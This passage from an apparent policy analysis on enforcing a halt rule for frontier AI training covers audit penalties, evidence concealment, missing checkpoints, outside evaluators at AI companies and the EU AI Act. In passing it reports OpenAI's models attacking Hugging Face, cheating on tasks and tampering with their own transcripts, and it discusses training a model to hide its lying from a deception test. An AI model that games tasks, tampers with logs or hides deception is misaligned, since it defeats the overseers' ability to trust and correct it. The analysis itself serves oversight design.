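For a small undeclared fine-tuning run, which chip inspections might catch 1.4% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $71 billion.

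A halt does not count towards these sums, because a developer that cheats, fails an audit and then has to stop training is roughly where it would have been if it had been honest. Even if discovery also wiped out the whole $1 billion gain, the developer would still have a 90% chance of going undetected and keeping it, so the fine would have to exceed $9 billion to outweigh the expected gain.

Few companies could pay such a fine. An agreement could add other penalties, such as a ban on training new models or personal liability for executives. Personal liability might be especially effective, because the people who decide to cheat would receive only part of the gain.

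### Hiding better instead of stopping

A developer can respond to a higher risk of discovery by hiding its actions better. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this choice. It starts from a standard result in the economics of law enforcement, that inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough, and asks when this holds for AI agents that can tamper with the evidence. The company that trains an agent also writes its objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. Gans and Holden say the mechanisms also apply to people, but people's limited wealth caps the penalty. Applying the model to developers under a halt rule is an inference.

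In the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward.

If erasing the evidence costs an agent less than the agent gains from the violation, no combination of penalty and audit rate will deter every agent. A developer that has deposited only hashes can erase checkpoint 700 at no cost.

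Advance knowledge of the audit does similar damage. Suppose a developer can pay an official $50 million to learn whether the body will audit its run, and then cheats only if no audit is coming. The bribe is worth paying if the chance of an audit is below 95%. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the developer never cheats when it could be caught. If inspectors draw their sample later, there is less to learn in advance.

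Gans and Holden think that one of the failures when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face was that the penalty was too small. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which could lose them only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so cheating was never worse than stopping. A developer that doubts it can repair its model would be in the same position if the only penalty for cheating were a halt.

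The model also predicts that stronger audits can leave the remaining violations better hidden. In an invented example, the penalty is $4 billion and an audit exposes a crude cheat 60% of the time. A developer can spend $200 million on careful concealment to reduce that chance to 5%. If the body audits 5% of runs, the expected penalty for a crude cheat is $120 million, while careful concealment costs $210 million, including the expected penalty. If it audits 20% of runs, the figures are $480 million and $240 million, so careful concealment becomes the less expensive way to cheat.

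| Gain from cheating | 5% of runs audited | 20% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Cheats crudely, with a 3% chance of discovery | Complies |
| $1 billion | Cheats crudely, with a 3% chance of discovery | Cheats carefully, with a 1% chance of discovery |

Quadrupling the audits deters the developer with less to gain but makes the one with more to gain harder to catch. An inspection body that found fewer violations after increasing its audits therefore could not tell how much cheating had actually fallen. Deterring the developer with more to gain at a 20% audit rate would take a penalty of more than $80 billion. If better records let inspectors detect carefully concealed violations half of the time, a penalty of about $8.4 billion would be enough. Spending on preserving evidence may therefore deter more cheating than spending on extra audits.

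Gans and Holden suggest reducing the gain from a violation, for instance by giving credit for stopping. If the body paid an honest developer $400 million towards the cost of a halt, the gain from cheating would fall from $1 billion to $600 million, and the penalty could fall from $10 billion to $6 billion. The payment would have to stay well below the cost of a halt, or developers might report doubtful triggers to collect it. Halting competitors at the same time would also reduce the gain, without any payment.

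Leniency for developers that confess is difficult to get right. With a 10% chance of discovery and an $8 billion penalty, keeping quiet costs $800 million on average, so the fine for confessing must be lower than that to encourage confession. But a developer that cheats, confesses and pays less than $800 million still profits. Raising the full penalty to $15 billion solves this, because keeping quiet then costs $1.5 billion on average. A confession fine between $1 billion and $1.5 billion would deter the violation and still make confessing cheaper than keeping quiet.

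### Missing and corrupted records

Suppose inspectors ask for checkpoint 700 and find that both the deposited file and the developer's copy are unreadable. The agreement could specify any of three responses.

| Response | Effect on an honest developer that lost data | Effect on a developer that destroyed the file |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Costs some time | Destruction pays unless other evidence survives |
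| Automatic halt | Costs as much as failing the trigger test | Destruction avoids any penalty beyond the halt |
| Presumption of violation | Brings the full penalty unless the developer can rebut it | Destruction gains nothing |

Even honest developers will lose some checkpoints. If each checkpoint has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming unreadable, a developer with 1,000 of them will lose one a year on average. An automatic halt after every loss would therefore stop honest developers regularly.

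However, the location of a missing checkpoint can help show whether a developer trained against the trigger. An honest developer has only about a 1% chance of losing one of the ten checkpoints nearest the fall in the deception score. If a developer that trained against the trigger has a 30% chance of destroying one, such a loss would raise inspectors' suspicion from 10% to 77%.

A second copy at another site makes the inference much stronger, because honest developers would lose both copies mainly through a shared cause, such as a software fault that corrupts every upload. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the same loss raises the suspicion to 97%. At the archive price used in the budget, a second copy of all 1,000 checkpoints costs about $168,000 a year, so requiring one would not be a hardship.

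A graded rule seems better than one response to every loss. If checkpoint 705 is missing but checkpoint 700 and the training data survive, inspectors can rebuild it by replaying the training from checkpoint 700, and a closer inspection is enough. If they cannot rebuild the missing stretch, a halt is reasonable until the developer shows by other means that the model is safe. The presumption of violation fits conduct the developer controls, such as refusing access, depositing junk or failing to make the second copy.

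The developer should be able to rebut the presumption, for example with a storage company's record of a fire. Promptly reporting a loss should count for less after day 70, when the developer already knows that its model failed the test.

Other parties can also destroy evidence. A rival government's hackers might corrupt a developer's files to cause a halt, and the body might lose files through carelessness. The body should therefore check that each deposit opens correctly and give the developer a signed receipt. After that, the developer would not be responsible for the body's copy.

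The suspect model might tamper with the record too, as OpenAI's models did with some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. If the agreement excused developers in such cases, they would have less reason to keep their models away from the logs.

### What outside evaluators can see now

Outsiders already work inside AI companies, but on terms the companies agree to. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. They were there to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to audit a training run.

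Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

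METR could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

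Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is closer to an audit of training records. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company examining, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. The access OpenAI promised for the first stage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions. These are three of the main items in the proposed deposit, but OpenAI chooses what Apollo sees.

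Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition would seriously hinder inspectors enforcing a halt rule, because they need evidence of intent. If an engineer told them that the 2,000 examples of candid reasoning were meant to hide the model's lying, they could not report it without independent proof or confirmation from the accused company.

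Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Whichever company is right, Apollo's only options are to complain publicly or leave the pilot.

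*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot at OpenAI by the nonprofit Transluce. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, while Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A halt rule would often concern such models, because a model still in training has not been released. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an uncensored copy of the findings, which shows that a company can accept a full private report alongside a redacted public one.

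OpenAI also intends to let METR assess misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. The terms Mowshowitz quotes would let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access and sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. If the assessment goes ahead, it would be a useful trial of the search methods an international body would need. But like the other arrangements, it carries no penalty, so it adds little deterrence beyond the risk of embarrassment.

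### Powers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document their training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of their data, and the computing resources they used. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

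If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

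Article 101 sets the fines for developers that refuse access or supply misleading information. They can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the Act, the Commission can impose them from 2 August 2026. A 3% fine reaches the $10 billion in the example only if the developer's turnover exceeds $333 billion. Withdrawing from the European market might cost a developer more than the fine.

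The Act does much less to preserve evidence. It does not require developers to keep intermediate checkpoints, rollouts or a dated decision log, so a developer could lawfully delete checkpoint 700 before the Commission asked for it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could inspect the run in the example on day 71, when its findings would be most useful.

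### What the draft agreement adds and what is missing

The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors much more physical access, starting with continuing access to the chips themselves. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Governments would look for hidden chips using intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a site it suspects. Interviews with researchers would help reveal forbidden research. Violators would face sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, action to disrupt their projects.

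These powers serve a different kind of rule, since the draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations. The run in the example is more than 100 times that size, so inspectors would only have to show that it took place. Under a halt rule, the run is legal until the trigger is met, and inspectors have to show what the training did to the model. A fine-tuning run of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, counted on its own, is also well below the 10²² operations at which the draft requires approval and monitoring.

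| Arrangement | Who decides what inspectors see | Who can limit the findings | Penalty for refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, through redactions | None in law |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, through redactions and attestation | None in law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, within the Act's limits | Confidentiality rules | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
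| 2025 draft agreement | The coalition's authorities | The member states | Sanctions and, if needed, disruption |

For a halt rule, an international body would need the access to chips that the draft grants and the Commission's power to demand documents. It would also need several powers that neither text provides: to receive the record during training, open the deposit without the developer's consent, interview staff without their employer's attestation, and send member governments an unredacted report. It should also be able to order supervised reruns on the developer's own chips.

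The body would also need inspectors who can recognise the evidence. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Ten inspectors at industry pay would cost $5 million to $30 million a year. Less qualified inspectors would be cheaper, but if their chance of exposing a cheat were 10% instead of 50%, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be five times as large.

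Governments may also be unwilling to use their inspection rights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, write that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator's patron is a great power. They propose automatic triggers that start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. Under a halt rule, a fall of more than eight points in the deception score between stored checkpoints could trigger an inspection. A developer whose score fell as in the example would then face an almost certain audit instead of a 20% chance of one, and the penalty needed to deter it would drop from $10 billion to about $2 billion.

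Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. If the council had to approve each inspection, either government could protect its own companies, so an automatic trigger would have to work without a vote.
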